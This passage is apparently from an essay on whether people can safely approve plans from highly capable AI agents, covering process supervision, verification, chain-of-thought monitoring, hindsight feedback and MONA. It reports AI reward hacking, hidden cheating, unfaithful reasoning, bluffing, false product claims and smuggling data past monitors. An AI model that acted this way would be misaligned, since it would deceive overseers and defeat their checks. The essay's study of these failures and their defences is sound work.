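Neither of Ought's reasons depends on process supervision being the more efficient way to train a model, and later research has made its efficiency less certain. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) notes that recent successes in learning directly from outcomes suggest the statistical benefits of process supervision may be less fundamental than researchers had thought. Ought itself had acknowledged that systems trained end to end had replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

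### What the case for approval needs

Christiano and Ought were mainly concerned with how to build AI systems. A principal who already has a capable agent, and wants to know whether to insist on approving its plans, needs a more specific argument:

1. The judge can tell good plans from bad ones.
2. The plan the agent states reflects its real reasons.
3. The agent will do what it said it would do.
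4. The principal can bear the loss from vetoing good plans that baffle the judge.
5. So the principal should let a highly capable agent act only on plans that the judge has approved.

A judge who cannot tell good plans from bad ones will approve bad ones. If the agent's stated reasons are not its real ones, she may be evaluating an account written to please her, and if the agent departs from the plan, what she approved is not what happens. Evidence has to settle whether these problems arise, because they depend on what people can check and how agents behave. The premise about baffling plans could be false even if the agent is perfectly honest and obedient.

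### The cost of refusing good plans

Christiano accepted that whichever was less able, the agent or its overseer, would limit how good the agent's decisions could be. He hoped to relax this limit by making overseers more capable as agents improved. Farquhar and colleagues accept a similar limitation in their training method, which rewards agents for steps an overseer approves in advance.

*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that this disadvantage will be very large for advanced systems. Byrnes considers an agent whose only goal is for its next step to look good to an overseer. Suppose it is designing an aeroplane and could email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The project may need exactly that information, but the overseer would have to understand the design so far, and some metallurgy,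 to see why. She would also have to pick this question out of perhaps a million similar ones that would not help. Unless she can, the agent has no reason to prefer the useful question, since getting the aeroplane to fly is not its goal.

Byrnes expects such an agent to be bad at gathering information, because the value of finding something out is often hard to explain to anyone outside the project. He also thinks the agent would avoid moves like AlphaGo's Move 37. He thinks thorough audits with AI help would reduce the problem but not remove it.

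This drawback comes largely from training an agent to seek only approval. If the agent is already trying to build a good aeroplane and the principal only vetoes plans, she can allow the email because she sees no harm in it, without knowing why it is useful. The drawback is therefore smaller if she refuses only plans that look dangerous than if she refuses every plan she cannot follow.

A short calculation shows when the stricter rule is worthwhile. Let *s* be the share of baffling plans that are good, *B* the average benefit of a good one and *C* the average harm from a bad one. Refusing all of them is better than allowing all of them when

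(1 − *s*)*C* > *sB*

If 90 per cent of the baffling plans are good, a bad one must do more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good for a strict veto to be worthwhile. If 98 per cent are good, it must do more than 49 times as much. A strict veto therefore gets harder to justify as the agent's plans improve, unless the rare bad ones also become more harmful. It is easiest to justify where mistakes would be severe and permanent. An obscure timetable change that staff could reverse within a week is very unlikely to do that much harm, but an obscure proposal to delete old referral records might.

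The calculation includes only the plans the agent submits. An agent that has learned what its managers approve may stop proposing anything else. The managers would then have no vetoed plans to estimate their losses from.

### An agent that knows it is being watched

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows how this can happen with human experts such as fund managers and politicians. In his economic model, an agent has private evidence about which of two actions is right but cares only about appearing able to the principal. He compares a principal who sees only whether the action succeeded with one who also sees which action the agent chose.

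His numerical example fits the hospital fairly easily. Suppose an agent has to recommend whether to change the timetable for a surgical list, and a change is right for half of all lists. Half of all agents are able, and neither the managers nor the agent knows whether this one is. An able agent's evidence always favours a change when a change is right, but is no better than a coin toss when it isn't. A less able agent's evidence is a coin toss in both cases.

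Suppose first that the managers see only whether the timetable turned out well. If agents follow their evidence, an able agent is right three-quarters of the time and a less able agent is right half the time, so agents are right 5/8 of the time on average. A success raises the managers' belief that the agent is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it to 1/3. (Prat's March 2005 draft gives 2/5 for a failure, but Bayes' rule gives 1/3, and the argument works with either figure.) The agent gains most by being right, so it follows its evidence.

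Now suppose the managers also see what the agent recommended. If they expect agents to follow their evidence, they will believe that this one is able with the following probabilities:

| Agent's recommendation | A change was right | No change was right |
|---|---|---|
| Change the timetable | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 1/2 |

An able agent never misses a needed change, so an agent that wrongly leaves the timetable alone must be less able. Able and less able agents wrongly change the timetable equally often, so that mistake doesn't help tell them apart.

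Consider an agent whose evidence favours leaving the timetable alone. There is still a 1/3 chance that a change is right. If the agent reports its evidence honestly, the managers' belief in its ability will on average be

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

If it recommends a change instead, the average will be

1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

The agent therefore recommends a change against its own evidence. Once every agent does this, agents are right only half the time, so over 800 lists the managers would get about 400 good decisions instead of 500. They would also learn nothing about which agents are able, even though they had more information than before.

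Watching has this effect only when one recommendation is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If able agents in the example could also recognise at least three-quarters of the lists that are best left alone, they could follow their evidence without damaging their reputation. The managers would then learn more by seeing the recommendations.

In Prat's model, only the fear of visible failure discourages agents from conforming, so hiding results makes conformity worse. His example is a health system reform, whose provisions the public can read at once but whose effects take years to appear. He concludes that an agent's action, or its intention to act, should stay secret until people can observe the consequences. This is a direct objection to approving plans in advance, and it is strongest for the slow tasks where Ought most wants to supervise process.

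Prat's evidence from real institutions is weaker than his theory. He cites a study by Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, who found that American pension funds performed worse than mutual funds. Pension fund managers explain their strategies to professional investors, while people who buy mutual funds usually look only at yearly returns. The finding is consistent with Prat's model, but the difference in performance could have other causes.

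Later theory also limits Prat's claim that seeing results does no harm. Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that seeing them can hurt the principal when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. For example, if nine out of ten lumps of a certain kind are harmless, a doctor who wants to be proved right may call such a lump harmless, even though the risk of cancer makes a further test worthwhile.

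Vetoes can also protect bad advice. Liu and Sanyal (2011), in *When Second Opinions Hurt*, consider a decision-maker who may cancel a recommended reform after bad early news. Nobody then finds out whether the reform was right, which encourages less informed experts to recommend it more often. Hospital managers who veto a plan likewise never see it fail, so a poor planner may keep its reputation.

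### How far Prat's model fits an AI agent

The assumption of private knowledge fits highly capable agents best, because they will often have evidence that their judges lack or cannot interpret. This gap is likely to widen as the agents improve.

The concern for reputation applies less directly to an AI model, which has no career. But if developers train a model on ratings of its plans, training reinforces whatever looks to the raters like the work of an able agent, which may have much the same effect. A model can also act on a reputation motive that someone gives it. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) had a language model play an agent that earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it. They told the model its true chance of success on each task, but it still claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail.

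This experiment shows what an AI model may do when its instructions reward being hired, but it doesn't measure how often deployed agents have that motive. In some situations the AI model bluffed less than the theory predicted, apparently because it underestimated how secure its reputation was. An AI agent might therefore conform less consistently than the agent in Prat's model, which calculates its reputation exactly. Prat also assumes that the agent doesn't know its own ability. An AI agent may have some idea of its ability, but Prat reports that such knowledge reduces the pressure to conform without removing it.

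Two other assumptions in Prat's model fit AI agents poorly. The first is that the agent chooses between two actions and cannot show its evidence. An AI agent can show the managers its calculations, and if they can check them, it does not have to choose between acting on its evidence and protecting its reputation. The second is that the principal cannot pay the agent according to results, whereas developers can reward results directly during training, at least for tasks where they can measure them.

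The largest difference is that Prat's principal sees the action but cannot stop it, and all mistakes are equally harmful. His model therefore leaves out the main benefit of approval. Approval could be worth the loss of 100 good timetable decisions out of 800 if it also stopped one plan that would have blinded dozens of patients. Prat gives the managers a reason to expect approval to do more harm than their record of vetoes suggests, but he does not show that the harm exceeds the benefit.

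### Whether a process is easier to understand than a goal

Ought's argument also assumes that people understand a system better when they know how it works than when they know only what it was trained to achieve. Ivan Vendrov questioned this in the comments on Ought's essay. He thought that if he knew the outcome and environment a machine-learning system had been optimised for, he could probably predict its behaviour and failures better than those of an equally good program with thousands of lines of human-written code. An attacker could make either fail with carefully chosen inputs, but he thought engineers could more easily generate such inputs automatically for the machine-learning system, and so protect it. He suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome than improving a complicated process.

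In another comment, Vendrov doubted that anyone would keep a system process-based for long, because its operators would be under strong pressure to optimise it for final results. A reader replied that optimising for a measure without understanding how the system achieves it risks bad behaviour in situations unlike those in training, which would worry even operators who cared only about their own business.

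This is also the best reply to Vendrov's first objection. Knowing an agent's goal and training environment helps to predict its behaviour in that environment, but once in use it will meet other environments. People knew that KataGo was trained to win at Go, but they could not tell from this how to beat it. Automatic searches found its weaknesses, as Vendrov would expect, but finding them did not make the program safe.

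Vendrov's objection is stronger for long plans than for short ones. The rule about unanswered letters takes two lines, and a manager who reads it can ask what happens to patients who have moved house. That would take her much less time than specifying every result the hospital wants. But she could read every line of a timetable that assigns 40,000 operations across a region without noticing that it leaves one clinic's patients waiting twice as long as the others. A program that calculated waiting times by clinic would show this at once.

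## Whether a human can check a plan made by a more capable system

The case for approving plans depends on the judge being able to foresee what a plan will do and on the plan giving the agent's real reasons. Either can be true without the other. A manager might correctly predict how the letters will affect patients without knowing why the agent proposed them, or might know why and still be wrong about the effect on patients.

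### Plans that rely on facts nobody knows

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Several points in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* concern checking. Yudkowsky has in mind a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI system that would destroy the world. His usual example is burning all the specialised chips that AI runs on. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it gives roughly the right idea of the scale. He argues that people cannot make such an act safe by checking the AI system's plan before they use it:

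1. People cannot already carry out a pivotal act, or they would not need the agent.
2. The agent's plan must therefore use facts about the world that people do not know.
3. A judge who does not know those facts cannot work out everything the plan will do.
4. So she cannot establish beforehand that the plan is safe.

He compares the judge to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. She would not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on laws of physics she has never heard of.

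The move from the second step to the third is weak, because the agent could explain the missing facts. It could ask her to wet her hand and blow on it, then tell her that a liquid evaporating inside the machine cools the air in the same way. She would then have a fair idea of why the design works, but she still wouldn't know what else it does. Twentieth-century engineers understood refrigeration very well, yet they filled refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons for decades before chemists realised in 1974 that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. Yudkowsky similarly says that an AI system's outputs pass through a huge and partly unknown world before they have their real consequences.

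The third step also sets a high standard. A judge rarely needs to know everything a plan will do, only whether any of it is unacceptable. The higher standard makes sense for the actions Yudkowsky is discussing, where one missed effect could be fatal and nobody would get a second try. His argument does not imply that hospital managers cannot check a timetable, since they can fix a missed problem the following month.

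### Whether checking is easier than producing

Christiano replied the same month, in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer*, that the claim was probably wrong, because experience in research and development suggests that checking is much easier than producing in almost every field. Wei gives everyday examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, including sudoku puzzles, which take a long time to solve but moments to check, and websites such as Instagram, which take engineers years to build though a person can quickly see whether they work.

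Christiano's argument generalizes from work that people have delegated to each other in the past. It applies to a highly capable agent only if the agent's work is about as easy for a judge to check as that past work. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the past work is a biased sample.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traces the belief that checking a solution is easier than producing one to the study of NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so Wentworth concludes only that checking is easier than producing among problems where checking is easy. His counterexample is the task of writing a computer program that eventually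 stops. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

One reader replied that the judge doesn't have to accept every possible program. She can send back a program she cannot follow and ask for one that obviously stops. Another reader suggested a better example, which also shows how much the producer can help. It is easy to multiply the prime numbers 101 and 103 to get 10,403. Someone given only 10,403 must search for the two primes to confirm that it is the product of two primes, and with primes of several hundred digits the search is infeasible on today's computers. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check is quick.

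Wentworth answered that a judge can send back any plan that looks doubtful to her, but an agent that wants to mislead her will look for a plan she is confident about but has misjudged. He also thought that people find checking easy mainly because they tolerate failures. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less work than writing it, but he expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. The reader answered that nobody would feel competent to write a paper under that threat either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

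This disagreement is partly about stakes. A meaningful chance of detecting a bad plan is enough when the principal makes many similar decisions and can stop using an agent after catching it once. But Yudkowsky describes a single, irreversible act, where a judge who can catch nine bad plans in ten still loses if she is given one she would miss.

The same reader conceded that it is extremely hard to tell whether software has a security flaw. He thought it was usually easy to confirm a flaw once someone had pointed it out, so other AI systems could do the searching. This is the idea behind AI-assisted checking. Someone else objected that fixing reported flaws never shows that none remain. Wentworth added that if some flaws were too subtle for people to recognise even when shown them, people would mostly not notice that such flaws existed. The reader proposed looking for intermediate cases, where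 an expert needs ten or a hundred hours to confirm a flaw after being told about it. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that misbehave, and found that lay people could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explained it. This is some evidence for his view, though the programs in such a contest are short and written by humans.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extended his objection to ordinary purchases. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find it bad in ways he had never noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a fault that buyers don't see. He fears that research delegated to AI systems will have the same kind of faults, because the people who order it don't know what to pay attention to.

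A reader of that essay had the opposite experience when he researched popular products, mostly learning about clever features he would never have thought of. He added that a buyer only needs a refrigerator that improves his life, not the best possible one. Someone approving a plan can often use that lower standard too. She is then likely to approve many plans that are worse than they could be, but that is much less bad than approving a plan that does serious harm. Wentworth's examples of household goods are mostly evidence of mediocrity, so his argument about adversaries is more worrying for safety.

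### A proof, a bridge, a drug and an election

Christiano and Wentworth are each right about some kinds of work. Formal proofs, which a computer can check, are the best case for Christiano.

Bridge designs are nearly as easy to check. An engineer can calculate how a proposed bridge will bear traffic, wind and changes in temperature in far less time than it takes to design it. But she checks for the ways bridges are known to fail, and that list may be incomplete. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it swayed sideways, and pedestrians made the swaying worse by adjusting their steps to it. The bridge closed after two days, and engineers took well over a year to fit dampers and reopen it. Nobody had tried to fool the engineers who approved the design. An unusual design from a highly capable agent would be more likely to fail in a way that is missing from the list, but an engineer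 can refuse unusual designs because cities can manage with ordinary bridges.

A new drug can be harder to check than to propose. A chemist can read a molecule's structure in minutes and may be able to make it within weeks, but she cannot tell from the structure whether it will cure people or harm them. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches patients, although experts picked all of them as promising. The trials take years and usually cost far more than proposing the molecule did. They are a reliable check, but they judge results, because they work by giving the drug to a small number of people and seeing what happens. A regulator therefore approves a drug before the public takes it but after the volunteers have.

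Political strategies are even harder to check, including those that everyone understands. In April 2017 the British prime minister, Theresa May, called an early election to increase her majority. Some polls put her party about 20 points ahead. The plan was easy to understand, but seven weeks later she lost her majority. The outcome depended on how millions of voters and her opponents would respond, and she could not test the plan in a few constituencies first. An adviser who understood politics much better than anyone alive might have good reasons to recommend a strategy that looks foolish, or might recommend a sensible-looking one that serves somebody else. Someone reviewing the strategy could check whether it was legal and factually correct, but would learn little from this about whether it would work.

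When nobody can check a plan in advance, judging it by its results isn't necessarily easier. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if each of 100 workers does his part correctly. When it fails, the worker who made a backup connector can't tell whether his part was to blame. It can be similarly hard to tell why an election was lost.

### What current AI models have shown so far

A writer who revisited Yudkowsky's list in 2026 thought that his claim about uncheckable plans was wrong about current AI models. By about April, the writer said, the models were much better than the writer at finding security flaws in software, largely because they were faster and more thorough. They could read an application's entire source code and test dozens of unusual cases overnight. But the writer would still have understood basically anything they could do if they had described it step by step.

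This counts against the view that an agent's work becomes incomprehensible as soon as it is better than a person's. It is weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's pivotal acts. One commenter argued that people might in principle be able to understand a design for machines that destroy the world's AI chips, but need months or years to be sure what else the machines would attack. The backlog of unchecked proofs among the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 is a milder form of the same problem. The commenter also pointed out that a plan is easier to understand when its author wants to be understood than when its author is trying to mislead the reader.

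### Searching for a plan that passes

An agent that considers many plans can defeat a reviewer who rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that each bad plan has a 1 per cent chance of passing review. If an agent searches 100 bad plans, the chance that at least one of them would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

With 1,000 bad plans, the chance that at least one gets past the judge is over 99.99 per cent. To keep that chance at 5 per cent, she can pass only about one bad plan in 2,000 if the agent searches 100 of them, and about one in 195,000 if it searches 10,000. Her error rate therefore has to fall roughly as fast as the agent's search grows, and a more capable agent can usually search more.

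The calculation makes two strong assumptions about the agent. The first is that it is searching for a bad plan that the judge will approve, either because the plan serves the agent's goals or because training rewarded only approval. The second is that it can predict her verdict without submitting the plan. If it had to submit all 100 plans, she would reject about 99 and stop trusting it well before the last one. An agent that can predict her verdicts submits only the plan she will approve, so she never sees the others that would have made her suspicious.

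The same judge, with the same skill as in the previous case, is quite safe with an honest agent. Suppose an agent draws up 100 plans, 90 good and 10 bad, and submits one at random from those that would pass. If she passes 95 per cent of good plans and 1 per cent of bad ones, 85.5 good plans and 0.1 bad ones would pass on average. An approved plan would therefore be bad only about once in 850 times.

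The calculation also treats the judge's errors as independent, but they probably have common causes. If all 100 bad plans depend on the same trick, and there is a 1 per cent chance that she doesn't know it, she would pass either all of them or none, so the agent's chance of success stays at 1 per cent however many it tries. On the other hand, she may pass 1 per cent of bad plans on average but half of those of one type. An agent that discovers this type needs only a few attempts to get a bad plan passed.

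Independence also matters for second opinions. If a second reviewer passes 1 per cent of bad plans too, and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, only one bad plan in 10,000 gets past both. The chance that a search through 100 bad plans finds one that passes then falls from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But two managers from the same hospital may both forget about patients who have moved house, in which case the second review adds very little.

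### Whether the agent gives its real reasons

The judge has good reason to ask why the agent chose the plan, because much depends on whether it is looking for her blind spots, but she may not be able to tell from the plan alone. The hospital's agent could propose the letters to find people who no longer need surgery, or just to shorten the list. Both goals lead to the same proposal, but they lead to different actions in cases the proposal does not cover, such as when the post office returns a letter unopened. An agent trying to find people who no longer need surgery would look for the patient's new address, while one trying to shorten the list would record that the patient had not replied.

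Reading a model's chain of thought seems to offer a way to check its plan. A language model writes text in small pieces, each of which depends on everything before it, so it can use its own writing as working memory. If a problem has too many steps for the model to do without writing them down, it has to put them in the text, where a judge can read them. But the model also does an enormous calculation between one piece of text and the next, and nothing forces it to write down what influenced that calculation. Yudkowsky notes that people's words are also only a trace of their real thoughts. He adds that an AI system that understands its situation can mislead people by choosing what to show them.

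Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it states the considerations that determined the answer. They can test this when they control one of those considerations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, it had almost certainly used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions.

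Silence in a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence. Suppose that a judge thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model used a hint. If models that use hints mention them 25 per cent of the time, and models that don't use them never claim to, then after reading reasoning without any mention of the hint she should still think there is a

0.5 × 0.75 / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43 per cent

chance that the model used it. If the model does mention the hint, she can be nearly certain. Hints may also make models look worse than they are on longer work, since it takes no written reasoning to copy an answer.

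On longer tasks, reading the reasoning can help a great deal. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating they studied when it could read the agent's chain of thought, and 60 per cent when it saw only the agent's actions. They then penalised the agent during training whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The agent kept cheating, but its reasoning showed fewer signs of it. Yudkowsky had already written in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Developers who want the chain of thought to remain useful as evidence therefore have a reason not to penalise what it contains.

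Faithfulness is a demanding standard, and a principal may accept less. OpenAI's researchers use *monitorability* to mean how well an observer, typically by reading an agent's reasoning, can predict whether the agent is doing something of concern. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025) judged most leading models to be fairly but not perfectly monitorable, and found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can match a larger model reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, although it uses more computing power overall. The source of an agent's extra capability may therefore matter, because a larger network that needs to write less gives the judge less to read.

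Earlier research found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. In September 2026, however, OpenAI said that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. A decrease in one model doesn't establish a trend, or mean that Astra's reasoning has become useless as evidence. But OpenAI had little to gain from reporting the decrease, and the plans of highly capable systems like Astra are the ones people will find hardest to check in other ways.

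Hospital managers who cannot establish the agent's motives can make the plan depend less on those motives. Before they approve the rule, they can ask what will happen to patients whose letters are returned undelivered, whose relatives reply for them, or who are already in another hospital, and write the answers into the rule.

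## Training experiments on feedback before and after the results are known

A judge who rates an agent's work during training affects what the agent does later, because training makes highly rated behaviour more common. If she tends to overrate a certain kind of plan, the agent may learn to produce such plans. Researchers have compared what models learn when judges rate the steps of their work, its results, or a forecast of those results.

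### Marking the working or the answer

The first comparisons used mathematics problems, where a computer can check the final answer and a person can check each step. *Outcome supervision* gives feedback based only on the final answer, while *process supervision* gives feedback on every step.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training a language model on school word problems. One version learned from whether its final answers were right, and the other learned to imitate solutions that people had written out. They gave wrong final answers about equally often, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent of the time. When the answer was right, however, human raters found a mistake in the reasoning 19.8 per cent of the time for the first version and 11.4 per cent for the second. The researchers then added a *reward model*,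 a second model that scores solutions, to choose among 96 attempts at each problem. Wrong answers fell to 16.6 and 14.8 per cent, and mistakes behind right answers to 12.4 and 4.4 per cent. The reasoning figures are rough, since the 12.4 per cent would be 2.1 if both raters had to see a mistake and 22.8 if one was enough.

Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only on whether final answers were correct, yet its scores agreed more closely with human judgments of the solution steps than with the labels it was trained on. They warned that this result might be specific to the problems they used.

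*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, with about 800,000 labels on individual steps. The researchers trained reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each problem, but did not train the model that wrote the solutions. The reward model that learned from step labels picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model that learned from final answers.

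The two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on identical sets, using a large reward model in place of the human labellers. Step labels again produced the better reward model. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found similar answer errors because a few step labels are about as useful as many final-answer labels. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this result a "negative alignment tax", because the safer training method improved performance, which people often expect such methods to reduce. It added that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

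The people who labelled steps for Uesato and colleagues had a correct solution to refer to, and those who worked for Lightman and colleagues had the correct final answer. Neither experiment therefore tested a judge who has to approve steps without knowing where they lead. The experiments are good evidence that telling a model where it went wrong helps, but much weaker evidence that a manager could find the flaw in a plan whose results nobody has seen.

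Training practice has since leaned towards outcomes, partly because step labels are expensive. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the final answer and the model is rewarded if it is right. Other approaches keep step labels but calculate them from final answers. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several such methods, including Math-Shepherd, which labels a step by having a model continue from it many times. If six of eight continuations reach the right answer, the step might get a score of 0.75. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that when agents act in the world, it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers estimate this from the eventual outcome. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that reward models for steps typically fail on problems harder than those in the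 two standard collections that the early experiments used.

*LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean, a proof-checking language. This avoids relying on final answers but works only for mathematics. Elsewhere, feedback described as "process" feedback may actually be a judgment of results.

### Advice that sounds good

Many developers train chatbots using people's ratings of the chatbots' answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People usually rate an answer straight after reading it. If the answer is advice, their rating is a forecast of how well the advice will work, and the advice itself affects that forecast.

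Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. Their main experiment takes place in an online shop, where a customer might want a television with 8K resolution. The shop offers three televisions, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see the features but the customer can't, so she has to ask before she buys one or leaves with nothing. Her *true utility* is

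- 0 if she buys nothing
- −1 if she buys a product without the feature she needs
- otherwise, the lowest price of any product with that feature, divided by the price she paid

For example, a customer who pays $1,800 for an 8K television when another costs $1,500 has a utility of 0.83.

The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and simulated what happened after they bought something. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training, in which a simulated customer chose the better of two conversations. They used another 1,000 for validation and tested the chatbots on 1,200 new cases. Some customers judged the conversations right after they ended, while others first learned whether the product had the feature they needed. The researchers call this later knowledge *hindsight*.

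With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, Llama-2-7B ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71. No purchase scores below −1, so at least 71 per cent of customers must have bought something without the feature they needed. On average, customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility both rose, to 0.41 and 0.18. With another training algorithm, utility was −0.51 from immediate ratings and 0.18 from hindsight ratings. The chatbots behaved much the same way when they recommended restaurants and online courses.

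In one conversation, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people use versions of Llama-3-8B trained in each way. Participants rated the chatbot once, then again after buyers had learned whether their product met their needs. Buyers could then return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

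| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the first rating did not correlate significantly with true utility, so those ratings alone would have given a developer little warning.

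The simulation did not have to be very accurate. When Llama-2-7B simulated the consequences instead of the model ten times its size, training still produced a utility of 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulation's errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. This explanation applies to the wording of the advice, but perhaps not to the choice of product. If a simulation consistently overrated one brand, a chatbot could earn better ratings by steering customers towards it.

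How much of the future the judge sees also matters. Liang and colleagues prove that if she sees *N* steps of consequences, her comparison of two chatbots can differ from the true one by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ)

where *R* is the range of possible rewards at each step, and γ, a number below 1, is the weight each step has relative to the one before. If *R* is 1 and γ is 0.9, the error can be as large as 3.1 after 10 steps but is below 0.05 after 50. The limit exists only because later consequences count for less. A hospital that cares as much about a patient's sight in five years as it does today would have no such guarantee.

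### Agents that gain nothing from later results

Seeing an action's consequences helps a judge less if the agent can arrange what she sees. Farquhar and colleagues were concerned about *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets an undeserved reward by taking two or more steps that work only together. For instance, it might weaken a test and then pass it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. It trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

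*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. Under MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the agent maximises only

immediate reward + approval

Approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. She can think as far ahead as she likes but must not use what happens afterwards. The method is a trainable variant of Christiano's approval-directed agents.

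Suppose the hospital's agent writes a questionnaire for patients, and the managers later score the agent by the patients' answers. Before seeing any answers, the managers give a searching questionnaire an approval of 0.8 and a bland one 0.6. The searching one will earn the agent a score of 0.5 and the bland one a score of 1. Ordinary training rewards the agent for approval plus the later score. Leaving discounting aside, that is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 for the searching questionnaire and 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for the bland one, so the agent learns to write bland ones. MONA rewards it for approval alone, so it learns to write searching ones. This works even if the managers do not realise that a bland questionnaire would inflate the score, as long as they approve of it slightly less.

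Farquhar and colleagues state this as a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control, meaning anything it could set directly to get more reward. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control its present and future situations and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent therefore has no reason to prepare a trick for later, but it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the step she is judging.

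In the researchers' test-writing experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded the tests for correctness but had no instructions to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward depended on how many of the tests the code passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. If asked for a program that counts the items in a list, it might test only an empty list, for which the right answer is zero, and then write code that always returns zero. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. The two models received the same feedback and differed only in whether the reward for the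 code also encouraged the earlier choice of tests.

The result also depended on the grader. David Lindner, who co-authored MONA, told Filan that the grader probably favoured thorough tests a little, despite its instructions, and that this was probably why the MONA version did not write trivial ones. Once MONA had removed the later benefit of easy tests, that slight preference seems to have been enough to prevent them. The researchers did not try a grader that rewarded correctness alone.

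The blocked-camera experiment used a much simpler agent, which moved boxes around a grid. It earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for each move. A camera watched the hole and ended the task after the first box. The agent could get both boxes into the hole by first blocking the camera with one of them. This raised its total score if it took fewer than 100 extra moves.

An agent that considered enough future steps learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent, which considered only one, did not. The approval was calculated from how a well-behaved agent would do the task, which is better guidance than most overseers could give. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they found a setting at which it succeeded without blocking the camera. In a third experiment, on loan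 applications, only ordinary training taught the model to smuggle forbidden information past a monitor.

### When approval depends on results

In a variation on the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task after each step, and used the copy's final score, instead of the overseer's forecast, as the approval for that step. The agent still considered only one step at a time, but reward hacking returned because the agent learned to write things that influenced the fixed copy. Math-Shepherd similarly scores steps by trying out continuations, a kind of label that Farquhar and colleagues rule out for MONA.

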